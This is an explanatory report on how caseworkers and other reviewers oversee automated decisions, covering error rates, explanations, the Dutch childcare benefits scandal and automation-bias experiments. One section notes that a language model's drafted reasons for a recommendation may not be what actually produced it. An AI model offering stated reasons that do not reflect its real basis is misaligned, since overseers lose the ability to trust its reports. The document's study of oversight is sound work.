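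Averages can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the honest claimants changed employer during the year, and the software wrongly flags 300 of them and 680 of the other 8,800. The overall false-flag rate is still 10%, but it is 30% for those who changed employer and about 8% for everyone else. If fraud is equally common in both groups, only about 5% of the flags on people who changed employer are correct, compared with 17% for the rest. Pell changed employer, so her caseworker should need much more than a flag to refuse her.

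To calculate any of this, the office has to check a random sample of unflagged claims as carefully as it checks the flagged ones.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

The caseworkers in this example never see the 40 fraudulent claims that the software missed. They may come to believe that it misses nothing, because all the fraud they have found was in claims it flagged. To avoid that mistake, they need to know how the office chooses the cases they review.

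Offices can also send reviewers a random sample of cases, or only the outputs about which the system is least certain. The second method depends on a score that measures uncertainty properly. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions that MPs had asked British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight ways of setting up the task, such as leaving out the worked examples or asking the model to reason step by step before answering. The eight setups matched human coders' existing labels about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time.

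Yorke then applied one rule to all eight setups, under which any answer with a score below 0.99 would go to a human. The rule picked out 0.9% of the answers in one setup and 41.0% in another. At those rates, a public body with 10,000 documents to sort would have 90 cases to review with the first setup and 4,100 with the second.

In the default setup, the rule helped somewhat. It sent 36.0% of answers to review, and the rest matched the human labels 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all answers. In the step-by-step setup, it sent almost nothing to review, and the answers that skipped review matched the labels about as often as the full set did (68.7% against 68.5%). A reviewer told that "uncertain cases go to a human" would have been wrong to assume that the other cases were safe.

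Part of the gap may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. Yorke took the highest probability the model gave to any topic code at one point in its output, and in the step-by-step setup that point may come before the final answer. The results therefore apply to this method and don't prove that reasoning makes models overconfident. No human reviewed the selected answers, so nobody knows how many errors reviewers would have caught.

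Hiding some information from reviewers while they work can be sensible. DWP does not tell the employees who check advance payments which requests its model selected, so they can't simply defer to it. But an office that does this can still tell its staff that the queue mixes the model's referrals with control cases, and in roughly what proportion. They would then have a fair idea of how much fraud to expect without knowing whether the model referred the claim in front of them.

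### What explanations leave out

Software can produce several kinds of explanation for a score. Feature-importance methods divide the score among the inputs. One of them, SHAP, starts from the average score and calculates how much each input moved this score up or down. If the average claim scores 30, Pell's 78 might consist of that 30 plus 36 points for the income gap, 9 for having two employers and 3 for everything else. Another method, LIME, makes small changes to the claim, observes how the score responds and fits a simple formula to the results.

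Either method would help the caseworker by directing her to the income gap. But she might mistake the 36 points for the strength of the evidence against Pell. They measure how strongly the model reacted to a figure, and it would have reacted just as strongly to a false one. The payroll transfer won't appear on a feature-importance list because the software had no record of it. The split between the two main inputs also makes them look like separate problems, although the same duplicated wages caused both.

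A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "This claim would have scored below 70 if declared income had matched the tax figure." The two figures would match if Pell had declared more or if somebody corrected the tax data. The explanation doesn't show which figure is wrong, but Pell's caseworker could take it to mean that Pell should have declared more. There are usually many counterfactuals, and the software shows only one or a few. Some are useless to a claimant, such as one that depends on the claimant being ten years older.

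Confidence scores, like risk scores, need to be checked against real results before anyone reads them as percentages. Even then, a confidence score of 90% is an average over many cases. The software could give Pell's case a high score because most past claims with such a large income gap were refused, and nothing in its inputs indicates that the tax data might be wrong.

The EDPS recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each output, but warns that explanations mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal a model's limits in unusual cases. A neat explanation can also make a bad output more persuasive, as it did for clinicians in an experiment the EDPS cites. The EDPS notes that many scholars prefer models people can understand directly, such as a short set of rules, for high-stakes decisions. A caseworker could follow every step of such a model, but she would still have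 to check the tax data.

### When a language model writes the assessment

Now suppose that a language model drafts the assessment of Pell's claim and recommends refusal "because the claimant failed to declare a second employer". Unlike a statistical score, the draft gives a reason, but that reason may not be what led the model to recommend refusal. The model produced it in the same way as the rest of the draft, by generating likely text. If the recommendation comes first in the draft, the reasons written after it can't have produced it. If the reasons come first, they may have influenced the recommendation, but the caseworker can't tell whether they did by reading them.

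The office can test the stated reason by running the same file again without the second employer. If the result is still refusal, but with a different stated reason, the second employer did not determine the recommendation. One test isn't conclusive, because the recommendation may change for no visible reason. When Yorke ran the default setup five times with identical settings, 65 of the 1,200 questions (5.4%) changed topic at least once. The office would need to run the file several times with the second employer and several times without it.

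Changing the setup had a larger effect. Across the eight setups, 24.3% of the questions received more than one label, even though overall accuracy was almost the same. One MP had asked about a refuge for women facing violence from their partners. The refuge was close to running out of money. The human coders and five setups filed the question under law and crime, while the other three chose social welfare. Both labels are reasonable. In a benefits office, a similar difference could determine which team reads a claimant's letter.

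A caseworker who doubts a model's answer has little reason to trust it more just because the model repeats it. In Yorke's results, all eight setups agreed with one another and disagreed with the human coders on 191 questions. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but the eight answers were not independent opinions because they came from the same model.

Yorke compared the model's labels and did not test whether its stated reasons were the real ones. The experiment also used a single model, which newer models have since surpassed, and a task with much lower stakes than a benefit claim. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a draft assessment would be wrong. They are better evidence that an office should measure how often drafts are wrong in its own setup.

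For drafts of this kind, the caseworker needs to know more. She should know which documents the model received, whether it received all of them, and what instructions the office gave it. The model's version also becomes harder to identify, because organisations often use a general name for a model that the vendor can later attach to a new version. Yorke used a general name too, and so could not separate the effect of the setups from changes in the model between April and September 2026. Britain's template for public transparency records lets organisations leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models.

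The safest way to decide Pell's claim is to treat the stated reason as an allegation and check it against the payslips and the employer's answer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch civil servants who reviewed childcare benefits knew that an application had been flagged but not why. The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model that the tax authorities introduced in 2013 to choose applications for checking. Its developers had compared correct and incorrect past applications. The model checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and added up points for those that applied.

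The system automatically approved applications with low scores. It sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, and payments to those families stopped straight away. The civil servant could label an application fraudulent but was not told why its score was high, according to an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority on which Amnesty relies. The score was a sum of points, so listing the factors behind it would presumably have been easy.

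One factor in the risk score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejects that claim, and it is hard to accept, since citizenship affected the score. A reviewer who saw "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a flag could have asked what that had to do with a childcare bill. Without the reasons, a reviewer could only search the file for something that might justify the flag.

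Applications often did contain errors. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received and stop all future payments. The model was supposed to find inaccurate applications, including those with honest mistakes, but reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however small the error was. They could hardly have done so in good faith if they had understood that the score predicted inaccuracy rather than fraud.

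The lack of reasons also hurt the families. Officials asked them for more evidence of their entitlement, but often gave no answer when parents asked what was wrong or missing. A civil servant who doesn't know why the model flagged a family can't tell the parents which document would settle the matter. The model also adapted with experience. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the result as a discriminatory loop in which the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones.

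By March 2026, 69,000 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The second figure may be too high. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven insiders and internal documents indicated that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims. Neither number measures the harm the model did, because the scandal also involved harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings.

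For the same reason, better-informed reviewers could have prevented only part of the damage. Even a civil servant who knew exactly why the model had picked a family might have found the missing signature, and the rules would still have let the authorities reclaim every euro. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined the tax office's answers about its current selection software and noted that in some cases no human was involved, or nobody knew whether one was.

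### Why knowledge isn't enough

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to classify these failures. They treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and argue that a person achieves it if and only if she meets four conditions.

The reviewer needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the setting. A factory worker next to a robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing software that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the output and report the problem to the vendor. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Pell's caseworker would have a pseudo-option if she could clear a flag on her screen but a manager automatically restored it.

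Epistemic access is their term for knowing enough about the situation in which the person has to decide. It covers the facts about the system set out above, the options available, and what each option would lead to. A caseworker may be sure that the 78 is wrong and still not know that she can pay part of the claim while she rings the employer.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. People lose self-control when they are exhausted or when the work is so dull that their attention drifts. A caseworker on her ninetieth flag of the day may know about payroll transfers and still fail to notice one.

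Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means she must want to reduce the risk while giving proper regard to the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both prevent unfair rejections and invite only the best candidates. If she can only remedy unfairness by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. The Dutch tax authorities' need to recover money created a similar conflict.

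Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so in their view an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This means that if a Dutch civil servant could not have known that citizenship had raised a score, it makes little sense to blame him for failing to object, and the responsibility lies with whoever decided what he would see.

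Knowledge also depends on the other conditions, such as having a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation than those who had one, and felt less connected to the crash that followed. The study measured how knowledgeable people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Still, a caseworker who can't change a decision has little reason to learn how the software works.

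Measures that help with one condition can harm another. Requiring caseworkers to explain every override may make reviews more careful. But Sterz and colleagues suggest that it may also lead to fewer overrides, because caseworkers who can't put their doubts into words will leave a wrong output alone. They also discuss showing a score only after the reviewer has formed her own view, because a reviewer who sees a high score first tends to notice the facts that fit it.

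Sterz and colleagues based the framework on argument and earlier research, and did not test it on reviewers. They also leave open how much of each condition is sufficient, arguing that someone overseeing a robot and a benefits officer need different things. But this vagueness limits what an office can do with the framework alone. "Sufficient knowledge" means enough to reduce the risk, and the office can only find out whether its caseworkers know enough by checking whether they catch errors.

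### Must caseworkers become data scientists?

Sterz and colleagues write that a reviewer can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as she knows enough to do her job. The AEPD likewise counts the resources of a supporting team among the things a reviewer may need. If the law expects every reviewer to understand the whole system, a manager could fairly object that the office hires caseworkers for their knowledge of benefits, and that few of them could calculate a false positive rate or would want to.

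The office can decide what the caseworker must know in advance by asking whether she would otherwise know when to ask for it. She has to know beforehand that payroll transfers cause trouble, because otherwise she won't think to ask a colleague about them. She can wait to ask how the office estimated the false positive rate until a claimant's lawyer disputes it.

| Subject | What the caseworker must know | What a colleague can supply on request |
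|---|---|---|
| Purpose and prediction | The score ranks claims for checking and reflects past staff decisions | How the office chose and labelled the past claims |
| Inputs | The main data behind the score and what they leave out | The full list of variables and the origin of a disputed figure |
| Threshold | Where it is and when it last moved | What a different threshold would do |
| Error rates | About one flag in seven is correct, and fewer for people who changed employer | The calculation, the sample and the margin of error |
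| Known failures | The current list and the signs to look for | Whether a strange new case fits a pattern |
| Version | Whether the software has changed since the list was written | What changed and how the new version did in tests |
| Selection | Why these cases are in her queue | How many fraudulent claims never reach it |

The middle column would fit on one page and requires no mathematics beyond proportions such as "one in seven". A radiologist or a credit specialist would need a different page, and someone investigating the whole system would also need most of the right-hand column.

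Some evidence suggests that reviewers want this kind of help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches such as using knowledge of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved marks. They also asked for a clear description of their task and for insight into how the system reached its decisions. The workshops were too small to be representative, and what participants wanted may not be what helps reviewers catch errors.

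This division of knowledge works only if there is a colleague who has the information and answers quickly. A small office may have nobody who can supply the information in the right-hand column, and a vendor may refuse to provide the figures unless the purchase contract requires it to. Speed matters because Pell's rent is due. If it takes three weeks to find out where the second employer came from, the caseworker will have decided without the answer, so she should be able to pay the claim in the meantime.

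## Do expertise and training help reviewers catch errors?

Laws on human review mostly assume that caseworkers will catch more errors if they are given a page of facts about the software, but an office that does this still has to check whether they do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world and asked whether research supports them. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

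Green objects that, according to most research, people can't do what these policies ask. They accept wrong outputs, and when they override a system they often make the decision worse. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also questions the basic idea of asking staff to check a system's predictions, since agencies usually adopt the system because it predicts better than those staff.

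Green also objects that human review shifts blame to the reviewers. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the promise of a human check makes a poor system look safe and protects the people who chose it.

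Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they adopt a system. An agency would explain in writing why the system suits the decision and then test how people use it. It would first test laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then the practitioners who would use the system. The agency could use the system that way only if the tests showed that people could oversee it and that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. In 2022 Green found no policy that required such tests.

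This proposal is easier to defend than the broad claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green's reasoning is strongest where the reviewer and the software have the same information, but Joan Pell's caseworker can ring the employer, which the software can't do. Green also thinks an agency should improve or drop a system that needs frequent overrides. But a fraud flag can be wrong six times out of seven and still be a sensible way to choose claims for checking, as long as somebody checks them before a claimant loses money.

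A reviewer may let an error through because she doesn't understand the system, doesn't know enough about the subject, has too little time or has something to gain by agreeing. Training can supply knowledge, but it won't reduce her workload or stop a manager from discouraging overrides. An experiment is therefore most useful to an office if it shows why reviewers let errors through.

### How much expertise helps

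Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers would correct an obviously wrong grade. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so anyone could work out the fair grade. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and others saw one that deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had proposed the grade, and told the rest that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own grades.

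When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague missed the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points, while those who thought it came from AI missed it by 1.58. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers found a gap of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50, roughly the range of effects that fit the data), which they report as a 22% increase. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, although that estimate was much less precise.

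The teachers did badly even without AI. When a supposed colleague's grade was off by three points, they still missed the fair grade by almost half that much, even with the right answer in front of them. Much of what looks like trust in AI may be a habit of staying close to any number they have already been shown.

Teaching experience didn't change the effect of the AI label. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to conclude that such people make worse reviewers. The researchers think teachers let harsh AI grades stand because strictness made the system seem competent. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios. The researchers also asked about competence only after the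 teachers had graded.

None of the four causes explains the label's effect. The teachers knew which answers were right, had no particular time pressure, and gained nothing by agreeing. Reviewers seem to defer to software somewhat even when they have everything they need to judge its output.

Experience matters more when the right answer is hard to see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans from 20 cases. They read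 each scan with and without software that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
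| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of mammogram readers did almost equally well. A hospital that tracked accuracy only on such cases would not learn which of its radiologists could catch a mistake.

The very experienced readers did far better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms. Experienced radiologists can compare the suggestion with their own reading, but they may not be confident enough to reject it when choosing between neighbouring categories is a matter of judgement and the product has just been right ten times in a row. False findings didn't sway the very experienced readers of brain scans at all, perhaps because they could recognise the harmless features, but that result rests on only 30 readings in each group.

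The radiologists in the mammogram experiment all had the same information about the software, so the differences between them mostly reflect knowledge of the subject. Other comparisons also suggest that expertise helps. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%. People would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, but a control group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast-imaging cases described in text, more radiology training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. The study included only 20 residents (doctors in specialist training), so the true effect could be much smaller.

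Beginners can also gain the most from a good system. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. A hospital that kept the software from them would lose that benefit, but beginners are the least able to tell when its advice is wrong.

### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied staff who answer a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used records on welfare, crime and health to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of the highest-risk reports were labelled "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's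 approval not to investigate them.

A technical fault then made the tool read some of the records as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done in 11,802 reports.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have carried the mandatory label no matter how low its displayed score was. Social workers' visits to the families supported the staff's judgement. Of the reports staff sent them in the same score range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and 15% of the others.

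Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate when a report carried the mandatory label by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of those reports, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. They showed little sign of noticing inflated scores below the highest range. The findings on inflated scores are the more relevant ones for somebody like Pell, whom software has wrongly flagged.

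De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did as well as they did. Staff heard the call, and they had both access to the original records and time to check them. Those records were correct even when the tool misread them. Staff had also learned the job before the tool arrived and knew how to interpret the records without a score. The tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led staff to skip the records.

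The researchers couldn't separate these reasons because they looked back at decisions made under a single set of conditions. New employees who have never worked without the tool might do worse. The study also covers only errors in which the tool departed from its own formula because it had lost some data. Staff who could see the missing data might not notice when the formula itself was wrong. Green acknowledges the study as evidence that staff can override many errors, but contrasts it with a larger body of research in which experts did worse with faulty advice.

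### What training adds

Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI can still follow bad advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

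The physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and half of the advice in the flawed set was sound. Reading a wrong recommendation therefore probably lowered a physician's score by more than 14 points.

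Both groups in the trial had taken the course, so the trial compared good advice with bad advice and doesn't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have scored 60% with the same errors. To measure the value of training, researchers would have to give identical wrong advice to trained and untrained physicians.

Studies of AI-literacy training for students have had conflicting results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It cites an earlier experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), which found that a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Neither is strong evidence about professionals, who know their subject but work under different pressures. Older research on automation, which Green summarises,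 suggests that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output.

Warning reviewers that the system makes mistakes gives them much less knowledge than expertise or training does. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, about 200 people classified samples with help from a biased AI. Afterward, 93% of those who had received a warning about errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong didn't differ significantly. The task needed no special knowledge. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 predecessor in which people sorted patterns of dark and light cells, participants made almost no errors except on the patterns where the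 AI misled them.

The warning experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of ignorance about the system, because the groups differed only in what they were told about it. A general warning helped a little. A warning about a specific fault, such as the double counting of Pell's wages, seems likely to help more, but the experiment didn't test one.

Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, also favours specific training. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she argues that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to learn how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course for teachers on that basis. If they test it with the same grading task and an untrained comparison group, they could show whether such training helps, which the physician trial couldn't.

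### Changing what reviewers see

Instead of training reviewers, an office can also change what they see on screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

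That is a useful gain, though the interval is wide and the trial tested the two cues together. The traffic light may have worked mainly because it flagged which recommendations to doubt. If so, physicians benefited more from a second opinion than from greater vigilance. The gain also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green, and a physician might trust the recommendation more than she would have without the light.

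Explanations have a poorer record. In a randomised study of 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over none. The students' confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they were right. Novices may lack the knowledge to tell a sound explanation from one that only sounds plausible, but experienced people have trouble too. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully offset the harm.

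More written analysis doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI model's advice, and some also received analyses written by a language model. The analyses didn't significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the AI, whether shown one at a time or all at once.

Asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the output is more promising. Green cites experiments in which this improved the joint result of human and algorithm, and *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists it among the strategies researchers have studied, along with delaying the advice and showing how certain the system is. The teacher experiment suggests why it could help. If a teacher had graded the exercise before seeing the 5, it could not have influenced her initial grade.

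Forming an opinion before seeing the score takes time, however, because the reviewer has to work through the case before getting any help from the software. It also requires enough expertise to judge the case. A caseworker who has never seen a payroll transfer would probably decide that Pell hid a job, and the score would then confirm her mistake.

### Whether reviewers notice discrimination

Bias is especially hard to catch in individual cases because a biased recommendation about one applicant can look reasonable. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre report an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or an AI designed to be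 fair.

Reviewers were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from producing discriminatory outcomes. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

The centre first wrote that the professionals "largely ignored" the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024) and later stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both can be true, since people who give advice little weight will treat good and bad advice much the same. An organisation therefore can't assume that reviewers who often disagree with a system are protecting applicants from its biases, because the reviewers may be applying their own biases instead.

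The experiment shows that working in personnel or banking did not by itself make people more sceptical of a discriminatory system. It was not designed to test whether more expertise, more time or different incentives would have helped. Even with better reviewers, organisations would still need to monitor outcomes across many cases, as DWP did for its advances model.

### Results across many experiments

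Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was stronger.

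A trial with 50 American physicians illustrates the second situation. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of the physicians a language model in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Telling physicians to trust AI less would have helped the ones in Pakistan, who used bad advice, but not these physicians, who failed to use good advice.

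The pooled result may not justify replacing reviewers with software wherever the software is more accurate, because in most experiments of this kind the person and the AI judge the same material, and nobody can phone an employer or ask a claimant for payslips. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled also predate today's much stronger models. As software improves, a reviewer's judgement of the same file will probably add less, and her ability to find information missing from the file will matter more. That ability was already the main advantage of the hotline staff in Allegheny County.

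### From the laboratory to the office

These experiments provide the least evidence about lack of time as a cause of failure. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, and none of the trials compared groups that had to work at different speeds. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. A caseworker with a long queue and no quick way to reach employers would therefore probably catch fewer errors than the laboratory results suggest.

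Incentives are almost as neglected. Participants in an experiment can override the AI without justifying it to a manager or falling behind on a target. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, yet they rejected a third of them. Every mandatory label required this approval, so the study doesn't show how many more they would have rejected without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability may therefore help or hurt, depending on whether managers ask about wrong refusals or slow ones.

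The advice in experiments is also wrong unusually often. Researchers made 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the physicians' recommendations wrong so that they would have enough errors to measure. If a hospital's software is wrong once in 100 scans, a radiologist gets little practice at catching errors and may stop looking for them. Pell's caseworker, by contrast, gets flags that are wrong six times in seven, and she may come to dismiss flags altogether, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion.

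Reviewers also have a better chance of catching errors when someone can establish the right answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where a true answer already exists, while most studies of algorithm aversion involve forecasts. A fraud flag is closer to a diagnosis, and a caseworker may be able to settle it with a phone call. A judge who doubts a reoffending score has no way to check what the defendant will do. Caseworkers therefore have a better chance of catching errors than judges, provided they have time to make the call.

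Real consequences may make people more careful, but they still accept some wrong outputs. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The failure rate was much lower than in the mammogram experiment, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Clinicians who can examine the patient and look at the trace themselves have more information than someone rating an image on a screen.

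A benefits office could learn more by running a version of Green's test with its own staff. It could give half of its caseworkers the page of facts about the software, give half of each group a shorter queue, and slip in some claims with known errors. If the page helped only the caseworkers with the shorter queue, the office would know that it needed more staff before more training.

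## When is expertise from outside the organisation needed?

Even a caseworker who caught every known error in such a test would miss some faults, because they don't show in any single claim. For example, the benefits office's software wrongly flagged 980 honest claimants. If ten caseworkers share these flags equally, each gets 98, of which 30 are for people who changed employer and 68 for people who didn't. Each caseworker therefore sees more mistakes about people who stayed in one job, although honest claimants who changed employer are about four times as likely to be flagged. She could discover this difference only if she knew how many people in each group the software had not flagged.

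A faulty target is just as hard to see. Joan Pell's software was trained on past staff decisions, so a caseworker who shares those staff members' habits will tend to agree with its flags.

### Three oversight roles

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three oversight roles, two of which extend beyond single cases. In real-time oversight, a person watches outputs as they appear and can correct or stop one before it does harm. Systemic oversight uses combined results, often from days or weeks of cases, and can lead the organisation to retrain the software, redesign it or change how staff work with it. Compliance oversight enforces the law and the organisation's contracts.

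In the hiring example, different people fill each role. Applicants record answers to interview questions, and software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription mistakes, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these can lower their scores. A tool warns the hiring manager about poor sound or a bad transcript, and she can then ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician checks whether particular groups' scores shift over time. Compliance officers judge whether the problems the others report amount to unfair treatment. The compliance officers or the technician can stop the scoring.

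This works only if people in the three roles talk to each other. If the hiring manager corrects bad transcripts without reporting them, the technician may never learn how many there were. Another weakness is that two people with formal responsibility may each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold several roles, which may be the only option in a small office, but then nobody else checks that person's judgement. They applied the framework on paper to four fields, including air traffic control, but did not test whether organisations that follow it do less harm.

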